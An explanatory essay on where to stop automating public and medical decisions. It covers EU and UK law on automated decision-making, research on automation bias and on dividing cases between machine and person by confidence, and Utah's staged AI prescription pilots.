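This works best where approval is harmless, but some approvals can do harm. A person released on bail may hurt someone else. An approved prescription can injure the patient who asked for it. Where a public body rations something, such as council housing, each automatic approval pushes someone else down the list.

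The rule also changes the mix of cases that staff see. In the example of a million claims, 63% of the files left for caseworkers come from ineligible people. A caseworker who refused them all without reading them would be right more often than not, but the 28,500 eligible people among them would be slightly worse off than under full automation, because they would have waited longer. South African grant applicants who failed automated bank checks took the government to court over a similar situation.

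### Article 22 and the score that decides

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. An example in the regulation of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of online credit.

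The organisation responsible for the data (the controller) may automate such a decision only if a contract requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Decisions based on health or other sensitive data may be automated only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

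Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its reach depends mostly on how that word is read. As Rijo recounts, Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", so having an official approve every score doesn't take the decisions outside Article 22. They also read the article as a prohibition, which binds the controller even if nobody complains.

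In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a decision split between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA said that it had only produced a number and that the bank had decided. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it, and the bank refused almost every applicant with a poor score. If only the bank's step counted, each firm could say the other was responsible, and the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation.

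The same reasoning could apply to a hospital or benefits office that buys a risk score from a vendor and nearly always follows it. In February 2025 the court added that controllers must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A controller that claims trade secrecy must take that claim to the authority or court, and can't use it to refuse the person's request.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, largely because its software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently closed some when low ratings persisted. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's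 deputy chair said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

The prohibition may not last in its present form, because the European Commission has tried to change that reading of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position on a wider package of GDPR amendments. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this sent the package into negotiations with the European Parliament, so it was not yet law.

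### Britain moves the person to the end

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A British organisation may now automate most significant decisions about a person if it gives them information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

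On the ten-level ladder, this allows a public body to move from level 5 to level 7. A person is then involved after the decision instead of before it, and only for people who ask. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, suggests that the duty to explain a decision's logic clearly may still hold back widespread use.

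Hospitals have less freedom to automate decisions than benefits offices. Under Article 22B, a significant decision based even partly on sensitive data, including health data, can be automated only with explicit consent, or with a contractual or legal basis combined with substantial public interest. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of an algorithm that sorts incoming hospital patients by urgency from their symptoms and history. If the hospital triages on that basis without meaningful human involvement, it has made automated decisions about those patients, even though a doctor will eventually see them all.

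The Act has three sets of rules on automated decisions. For most organisations, a decision is automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The same test applies to law enforcement, but only adverse effects count as significant, so an automated decision in someone's favour needs no safeguards. For the intelligence services, a decision is automated only if nobody had an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. If an analyst could have looked at a case but didn't, the decision would not count as automated, though it would under the general test.

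### What counts as meaningful

The Act doesn't define meaningful human involvement. It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers settle particular cases by regulation. The test matters because organisations apply it to themselves. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that when the ICO looked at recruitment, many employers called their tools decision support, but the evidence suggested that the tools often made decisions without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also found that organisations were applying the test inconsistently. Final guidance was still pending in November 2026, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

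Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights set out a fuller standard for human review on 14 September 2026. As *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises it, the reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. A caseworker could meet the committee's condition but not Crick's if she sees that a refusal is wrong but lets it through because each override needs a manager's approval and she has 60 files left.

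The reviewer's independence is the hardest part to secure. If she sees "refuse, 94%" before opening the file, she can't easily know what she would have thought without seeing the software's recommendation. An office could have her record her own view first, but then she does the whole job and the software saves no time on her cases.

### Advice that an official adopts

Two British councils could use the same software and reach the same refusal, yet owe their claimants different safeguards. If the first lets the software refuse a claimant directly, she is entitled to all four safeguards. If an official at the second spends ten minutes on the file, finds the software's recommendation persuasive and signs the refusal, Article 22C gives the claimant none of the four, because the official was meaningfully involved. The recommendation may have mattered just as much in both cases. Equality law,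 administrative law and the general data protection principles apply to both councils, but the second has fewer specific duties, and its claimant may never learn that software was involved.

The meaningful-involvement test doesn't close this gap, because it catches officials who sign without thinking, and this official did think about the case with the machine's conclusion in front of her. The SCHUFA judgment might help a claimant in the EU, because the court looked at how strongly the bank relied on the score. British courts may consider that judgment but don't have to follow it.

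Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, proposes filling the gap with a case about grammar schools. (He is not the Aziz Huq who argued against a right to a human decision.) In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective schools. That left it little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary judged the council unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock reasoned that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

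Samiul Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on a system's recommendation has to inquire into the system as well as the claimant. It should find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is, and it should ask more the more it relies on the system. For example, a council that uses a tool to rank housing applicants would need to know whether anyone had tested the tool on applicants like its own. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where key inputs came from.

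A big limitation of the duty is that courts leave it mainly to the authority to decide what to investigate, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks it is sufficient, because information about a system becomes central to a rational decision once an authority relies on the system. Craig's worry seems stronger in practice, because a council with a vendor's brochure and one favourable test could say that it had inquired, and a court might well agree. Someone also has to discover that software was involved before they can sue.

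Older legal doctrines also support leaving the decision to a person. An official who holds a statutory power must exercise it personally and with an open mind. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) argues that relying uncritically on a tool probably breaches that duty. Yet their guide also says that institutions should stop people interfering with a machine's output on subtasks where it clearly outperforms them. The two positions are compatible only if someone can separate the calculation from the judgment. That is easy in some decisions, such as those that involve adding up income, but harder in deciding whether a parent is fit to keep a child.

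The Joint Committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary published the same day, the committee says that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not enough, and asks for stronger UK GDPR rules. It also wants an obligation to disclose when and how AI is used wherever a system can significantly affect people. That obligation would cover the second council's claimant, because it doesn't depend on who signed. The government had two months to reply. The deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

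### Regulating the system whoever signs

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act avoids the British gap by attaching its duties to the system. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding eligibility for public benefits, triaging emergency patients and helping judges apply the law. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Whoever uses a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

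Institutions don't have to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, Article 14 will require that people be able to oversee a system, and meeting that requirement won't show that they do. Ben Green reviewed 41 oversight policies in 2022 and argued that they often expect reviewers to do things people can't do reliably.

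Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2019, also covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. It ties the human role to how much harm a decision could do and how long the harm would last. A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score puts the system at one of four levels:

| Impact level | Likely effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
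| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person |

A late tax refund and a month in jail would be assigned different levels, however accurate the software was in each case. This gives the institution a reason it can state and defend for where it stops automating, which "human in the loop" doesn't. The system is weakest between levels II and III because the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and could avoid having to put a person on every decision by describing a benefit cut as short-term.

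## The case for dividing the cases between machine and person

Canada's directive applies the same rule to every decision of a given type. At level III, a person decides even the clearest case, and if the software recommends the right answer 97 times in 100, that person will usually just agree with it. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued in 2019 that human oversight is most dangerous when a system is reliable but imperfect, because people grow complacent and miss its occasional mistakes. The danger is smaller with a worse system, because people stay alert, and with a near-perfect one, because there are few mistakes to miss.

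Their preferred remedy is to give the machine and the person separate work, so that neither has to monitor the other. An institution can do this by splitting a decision into tasks. It can also use selective automation, which splits the caseload by the machine's confidence.

### What Bainbridge saw in control rooms

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about the people who run industrial plants. Computers had taken over much of the routine control, leaving operators to notice when something went wrong and step in. Bainbridge found it ironic that designers tried to remove operators for being unreliable, yet left them the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process back to manual control.

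Zerilli and his colleagues draw four difficulties from Bainbridge's paper. One is capacity, because a computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check its reasoning as it works. If a plant installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, an operator who disagrees with it has no good way to tell which of them is right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

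Supervising an automated system also requires sustained attention. Citing experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Some industrial plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

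Zerilli and his co-authors are most concerned about operators' attitude. An operator whose system has worked for months starts to assume it always will, and turns to other things. They report that this happens to experts as well as novices and that training does little to prevent it.

The last reason for dividing the cases is to maintain people's skills. Operators who only watch an automated plant lose the ability to run it by hand, and they need that ability most when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned before automation, which the next generation would not have.

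### Three ways out

Zerilli and his co-authors don't think training can eliminate complacency, so they look for arrangements in which it does little harm. An institution can use a plainly weaker tool that nobody would trust blindly. It can still be worth having if it draws on information the person lacks, as a reoffending score does when it rests on thousands of past cases. The risk is that the tool gradually improves and the judges using it relax without anyone noticing.

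A second option is to divide the task between machine and person. At some airports an automatic gate checks passports while customs officers and sniffer dogs do the rest. The person should then leave the machine's part alone, and in many cases perhaps not even see its output. But if the gate is only fairly reliable and an officer still has to monitor it, complacency returns, and may be worse because the officer has other work to do. Under this proposal, each automated part should therefore be better than a person at that part, at least where the stakes are high.

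If no such system exists, the remaining option is to wait for one.

Their main example of a good division is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers injuries regardless of fault. It handles about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it was preparing to let software accept the simple ones. The software first checks that a claim is complete and looks for words that identify the type of accident. A statistical model trained on 12 million past claims then estimates the probability that the corporation should accept it. If that score is above a set threshold, the software accepts the claim. If not, the software scores the claim for complexity and accepts it if that score is low enough. Staff handle all other claims, and the software can't decline any.

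The authors call the automated part essentially free of risk. That is nearly true for claimants, for the reasons the last section gave for automating approvals. It is less clear for the corporation, because the model learns from records of past claims, which show what staff accepted but not whether they were right to accept it.

Bainbridge had doubted this kind of solution long before. Engineers had lists of what people and machines each do best, but she thought it was no longer enough to assign tasks from these lists, because they ignored how the person would stay skilled and motivated. Taking away the easy parts of a job can also make the hard parts harder, which is a problem for anyone who divides cases by difficulty.

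### Whether the danger vanishes at high reliability

According to Zerilli and his co-authors, the danger from complacency falls practically to zero once a system is reliable enough. The number of errors that get through is the number the machine makes multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. Here are three systems, with invented catch rates that fall as the system improves:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors per million cases | Share reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
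| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100,000 | 80% | 20,000 |
| 97% | 30,000 | 20% | 24,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |

The second system is better than the first but lets more errors through, because the reviewers have become less careful faster than the machine has improved. The third would let only 1,000 errors through even with no reviewers. So the claim is right about the number of errors if the system really is close to perfect.

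But the paper treats "near perfect" and "better than human" as the same threshold, when a system can outperform people and still be far from perfect. One of its examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75% of the time, against 60% for a group of legal experts. Someone who approved the software's output unread would do better than the experts did alone, but would let through many mistakes that an alert reader might have caught.

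It's also hard to show that a system is nearly perfect. To be 95% confident that it errs less than once in 1,000 cases, an agency would have to test it on about 3,000 randomly chosen cases, with a trustworthy answer to check each one against, and find no mistakes. Even then, an error rate doesn't measure how serious the errors are. A tax office could tolerate 1,000 late refunds in a million, but 1,000 missed brain haemorrhages at a hospital would be a scandal.

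### Chow's rule

Few systems are near perfect on every case, but many are very accurate on the cases where they are most confident. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a pattern recognition paper, gives the standard rule for using that confidence to decide which cases to reject. Rejecting a case means declining to classify it, usually so that a person can.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the system gives one of them probability *p*. If it picks the likelier answer, it is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Count an error as a cost of 1 and a referral to a person as a cost of *c*. Deciding then costs 1 − max(*p*, 1 − *p*) on average, so the machine should decide when

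$$\max(p,\,1-p)\;\ge\;1-c$$

and refer the case otherwise. If a referral costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine decides whenever it is at least 80% sure. If a referral costs half as much as an error or more, it never refers anything, because even a coin toss is as cheap.

An agency can also assign different costs to different errors. Suppose a caseworker's review costs £20, a wrongful payment £100 and a wrongful refusal £1,000. By the same reasoning, the software should pay a claim when the chance that it is ineligible is at most 20%, and refuse it only when the chance that it is *eligible* is at most 2%. A legal ban on automatic refusals amounts to setting the cost of a wrongful refusal so high that no level of confidence is enough.

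Chow's rule is incomplete because it assigns the same fixed penalty to every case handed to a person. People make errors too, and they make more of them on some cases than on others.

### Adding the person to the rule

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper that they revised in August 2026, fill this gap by measuring how well people do. Suppose a calibrated system gives a statement a probability *x* of being true, and a person sees that figure before deciding. *V*(*x*) is the chance that the person classifies the statement correctly. The machine alone would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), so the rule is to automate when

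$$\max(x,\,1-x)\;>\;V(x)$$

and to give the case to a person otherwise.

A perfectly rational person who sees the machine's assessment would depart from it only when they know something better. *V*(*x*) would then never fall below the machine's own accuracy, so this person would never trigger the rule. Automation improves accuracy only because real people use the assessment less well than this.

The method assumes that *V* depends only on *x*, and not on the wording of the assessment or the range of more precise assessments that a single figure averages over. If so, an institution can measure *V* once, by showing people every assessment, and then predict how any other division of the cases would perform instead of testing each one.

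### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on short factual statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. The machine was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model when the experiment ran in 2024, and it had no internet access. The participants were ordinary people from an online panel. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at a larger prize.

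In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the machine's assessment in view. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the machine alone. But they did better than the machine on some statements and worse on others. When the assessment was 0.5, which is uninformative, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

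In the second stage, another 2,000 people judged eight statements under each of five policies:

| Policy | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Machine decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its assessment | 74.9% |
| Machine decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see a signal with three levels | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact assessment | 72.3% |
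| People decide everything without the machine | 68.9% |

Both divisions outperformed both the machine alone and people with the machine's help. The gains are small, with the best policy beating full automation by 1.6 percentage points, but the saving in work is much larger. People spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the exact assessment in view, and about 20 seconds under the best policy, counting automated statements as taking no time.

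The difference between the top two policies is too small to distinguish from chance. Once the machine has decided the cases where its confidence is high, its assessments of the rest are mostly close to 50/50, so people lose little by not seeing them. This matters because a reviewer who sees "refuse, 94%" before she opens the file may not judge it independently. An office that divides its cases well may be able to hide the machine's recommendation on the referred ones and get an independent judgment with almost no loss of accuracy.

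People did worse than the machine where it was confident partly because they put in less effort. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the machine's assessment was 1 than when it was 0.5. The larger cause was overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the machine would raise it by only 0.1.

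The first-stage forecasts were fairly accurate, with every policy's result within 1.6 points of its forecast. The largest error was for people working without the machine, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the machine are slightly easier for people too.

### A better machine

Agarwal and colleagues then asked what would happen with a web-connected GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models in mid-2026. They combined their 2024 estimate of *V* with Sol's assessments of 5,000 statements, without recruiting new participants.

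Sol alone is right 86.4% of the time, and the best division of cases between Sol and people raises that to 86.7%. People would still decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but most of these are borderline cases where people are barely better than Sol. An institution would be paying people to decide one case in seven to get three or four more correct answers per thousand cases overall. If people decided every case with Sol's assessment in front of them, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

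These figures probably understate Sol's accuracy. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors by hand and found that 12 were due to a wrong or ambiguous answer key. If that small sample is typical, Sol was actually wrong on about 5% of the statements.

On a task like this, the case for dividing the work is nearly the same as the case for full automation. The two differ only where people know or notice things that the machine's output doesn't reflect.

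### One thousand cases

Suppose an office has 1,000 cases. On 600 of them, the machine's confidence score is high and it is 97% accurate, while people who see its assessment are 93% accurate. On the other 400, the machine is right 65% of the time and people 75%.

| | Right on the 600 | Right on the 400 | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People decide everything | 558 | 300 | 858 |
| Machine decides everything | 582 | 260 | 842 |
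| Machine decides the 600, people the 400 | 582 | 300 | 882 |

Here people are more accurate than the machine overall, so an office that compared only the totals would keep them on every case. Dividing the cases gets 24 more right than that and leaves staff with 400 files instead of 1,000. But its advantage over full automation depends entirely on those 400. If a new version of the machine got 74% of them right, dividing the cases would produce only four more correct decisions than full automation.

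Dividing the cases still leaves 118 errors. A hundred are in files that somebody read, but the other 18 are among the 600 automated cases, where nobody sees them. People would have made 42 errors on those 600, so the claimants as a group are better off. But a caseworker would have decided some of the 18 correctly.

This arrangement avoids complacency because nobody monitors the machine's decisions, but that means the office has to check for these errors deliberately. If it rereads a random 60 of the 600 files, it will find about two of the 18 errors on average, and it will find none about one time in seven.

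### When the confidence is wrong

Dividing the cases depends on identifying which ones the machine is likely to get wrong. Chow's rule is optimal when the true probabilities are known, but an institution only has estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when these estimates are inaccurate, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. Good estimates are particularly hard to get from deep neural networks, according to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

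The objection is somewhat weaker than it looks because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, applying Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a case falls on. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. An institution can also correct a system's stated confidence by comparing it with known outcomes, as Agarwal and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

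Language models add a complication because their confidence can be measured in more than one way. For the experiment, the researchers used the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to "true" and "false" as its next word. When they asked it to state a probability instead, its accuracy dropped from 73.3% to 67.5%. Newer reasoning models don't readily provide those word probabilities, so the researchers had to ask Sol to state one, and its answers often looked rounded.

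Even a corrected overall figure can hide a group on which the machine is less accurate, just as average accuracy can. Suppose the 600 confident cases are 500 people with steady wages, on whom the machine is 99% accurate, and 100 with irregular earnings, on whom it is 87% accurate. With a stated confidence of 97%, it would look perfectly calibrated across all 600. But caseworkers who are 93% accurate on both groups should decide the irregular earners' cases.

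### What is left for people

Bainbridge's warning about taking away the easy parts applies to the 400 cases. The calculation assumes that people are still right on 75% of them when they see no others. There is now some evidence that people's accuracy changes with the mix of cases they see.

In an experiment reported in *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. The images came from a set that a machine had referred to people. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, while in the other two groups 90% of the images were of one kind. People correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies when the mix was even, but only 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth.

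Radiologists and airport screeners tend to miss rare things, but these participants did worse on common ones. Perhaps, after a long run of the same answer, they began to doubt it and switched, as students do on a multiple-choice test when the answer has been "B" five times in a row. The researchers found some signs of this but don't regard it as settled.

In practice, the cases referred to people are likely to differ in mix from those left to the machine. The same researchers trained three referral methods on chest X-rays, and about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods referred 10% of all images, they referred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

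Nobody had told participants in the galaxy experiment what mix of cases to expect. In the fact-checking experiment, people who judged only the doubtful statements, without seeing the individual assessments, knew what share of those statements were true and did about as well as predicted. This suggests the easy precaution of telling caseworkers roughly what share of the files they receive turn out to be eligible.

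Professionals also react to the referral itself. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For each patient, an AI model predicted whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were present. In one group, the system withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

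On those conditions, the clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they had no AI. They had each confirmed that a deferral didn't mean the patient was free of the condition, but many seem to have taken it that way. The rise was 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and 13 among the rest, though the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably. The AI withheld advice and never decided anything, so the study isn't a direct test of dividing cases. It does undermine the assumption that people treat a referred case as they would have without a machine.

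Hard cases are tiring as well. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical load is 50. The paper models people's accuracy as rising while they warm up and then falling as they tire, and its method returns some difficult cases to the machine late in a session. In the 1,000-case office, staff have fewer files than before, which should help unless the agency cuts staff in proportion.

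### From fact-checking to clinics and courts

The participants in the fact-checking experiment were amateurs who were paid small sums to judge neutral statements, and they learned the right answer after each one. Doctors and caseworkers have more training and more at stake, and they often never find out whether they were right.

Professionals may also misuse a machine's advice in a different way. Agarwal and colleagues compare the fact-checkers in their study with professional radiologists from an earlier one. On a scale where 1 is roughly the correct weight, the radiologists gave the AI's information a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.87, while the fact-checkers gave the AI's 0.8 and their own 1.6. Both groups relied too little on the machine relative to their own judgment, so automating the cases where the machine is confident could help in either setting. But a warning against overconfidence,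 which might help the fact-checkers, could worsen the radiologists' decisions.

Another difference is whether the person has information the machine lacks. The fact-checkers often did, because they could search the web and GPT-4o could not. A radiologist and a scan-reading program use the same image, so the same cases may well be difficult for both. Referring those cases to the radiologist would then gain little, unless the radiologist can also examine the patient or read the notes.

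Courts face a more basic problem, because *V* is a rate of correct answers, and correct answers are only partly known for bail and don't exist for sentencing. A court could still pick a confidence threshold and send the sentencing cases that fall below it to a judge, but it couldn't measure whether the judge decides them better than the machine.

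## The case for extending automation in stages as evidence comes in

An institution needs to know how accurate the machine and its staff are on each kind of case to divide the cases well between them. With a new system, it can't know this before the system is in use. Supporters of *staged release* conclude that no institution can fix the right stopping point in advance. They would start with a person approving every decision, count the errors, and remove that review in steps as long as the count stays low.

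At first, the reviewer checks decisions before they take effect, which protects the patient or claimant and also measures the machine's accuracy. Once the review comes after the decision, as in the monthly audit of traffic fines, it mainly measures accuracy.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying staged automation on medical prescriptions. In 2024 its legislature created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pilots start under supervision, which is lifted when the evidence supports it rather than on a fixed schedule.

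The first prescribing pilot went to Doctronic, a company whose system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system looks up the latest prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It either sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

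The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, requires physicians to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes out. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it goes out, and from then on they check 5–10% each month. The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no required level for these measures.

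The count of 250 was also weaker than it looked, because it averages little more than one patient per drug across 190 drugs. The system could have begun renewing a drug unsupervised before any physician had checked its work on that drug. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. The office also removed flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (for headaches) from the list.

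### What the first months showed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months in, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents. Where physicians and the system had disagreed, Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit to later phases.

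Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, based on what it calls a small sample. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

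The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because the second physician saw only the disputed cases, and so could raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer test would also have the second physician recheck some of the renewals the first had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

Both figures measure whether the physician and the system agree, not whether they are right. If both overlook a drug interaction, the case counts as a success. The phases also lack a comparison group, unlike the randomised trials of AI in breast screening, so they can't show whether patients fare better than they would with an ordinary doctor.

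Physicians thought the system had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined a renewal. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well help patients, but the results so far would then be for an earlier version of the system.

### Acne treatments from Nolla Health

Renewals are a fairly safe place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's system issue *first* prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from low-risk creams and gels and must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations.

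ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

The state's own account is stricter in some places and looser in others. It requires two independent physicians to approve each early prescription, but describes the later reviews as weekly and then monthly, covering at least 10% of cases. Unlike the Doctronic agreement, it also sets a numerical threshold. A pilot can apply to leave the first stage only after physicians have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stops" (the rules that block patients such as pregnant women) "across hundreds of cases". A first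 stage of 100 patients would be unlikely to produce that many cases.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that a state can waive only its own rules. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal review. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

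### What a hundred clean cases can show

Suppose physicians check Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no serious error. A system that makes a serious error once in every 50 cases would still have a 13% chance of producing such a record. If *p* is the true error rate, the chance of *n* cases without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

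Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The limit is the highest rate that is plausible given a clean record, and the true rate may be far lower.

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Chance of such a record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
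| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

After 100 clean cases, a rate of 3% is still plausible. At that rate, the 500 patients in Nolla's second stage would receive about 15 seriously wrong prescriptions before any physician looked at them. An institution might accept that risk for acne cream, but probably not for the blood thinners on Doctronic's list.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many cases someone checks. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in its second phase, but the agreement has physicians review all 1,000. If reviewers found no errors in 1,000 cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate would be about 0.3%, compared with about 3% if they checked only 100.

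Hard stops also need a separate count, because only patients who should have triggered a hard stop can show whether the system catches them. If the first 100 patients included ten such cases and the system caught them all, it could still plausibly miss up to 26% of such cases in future.

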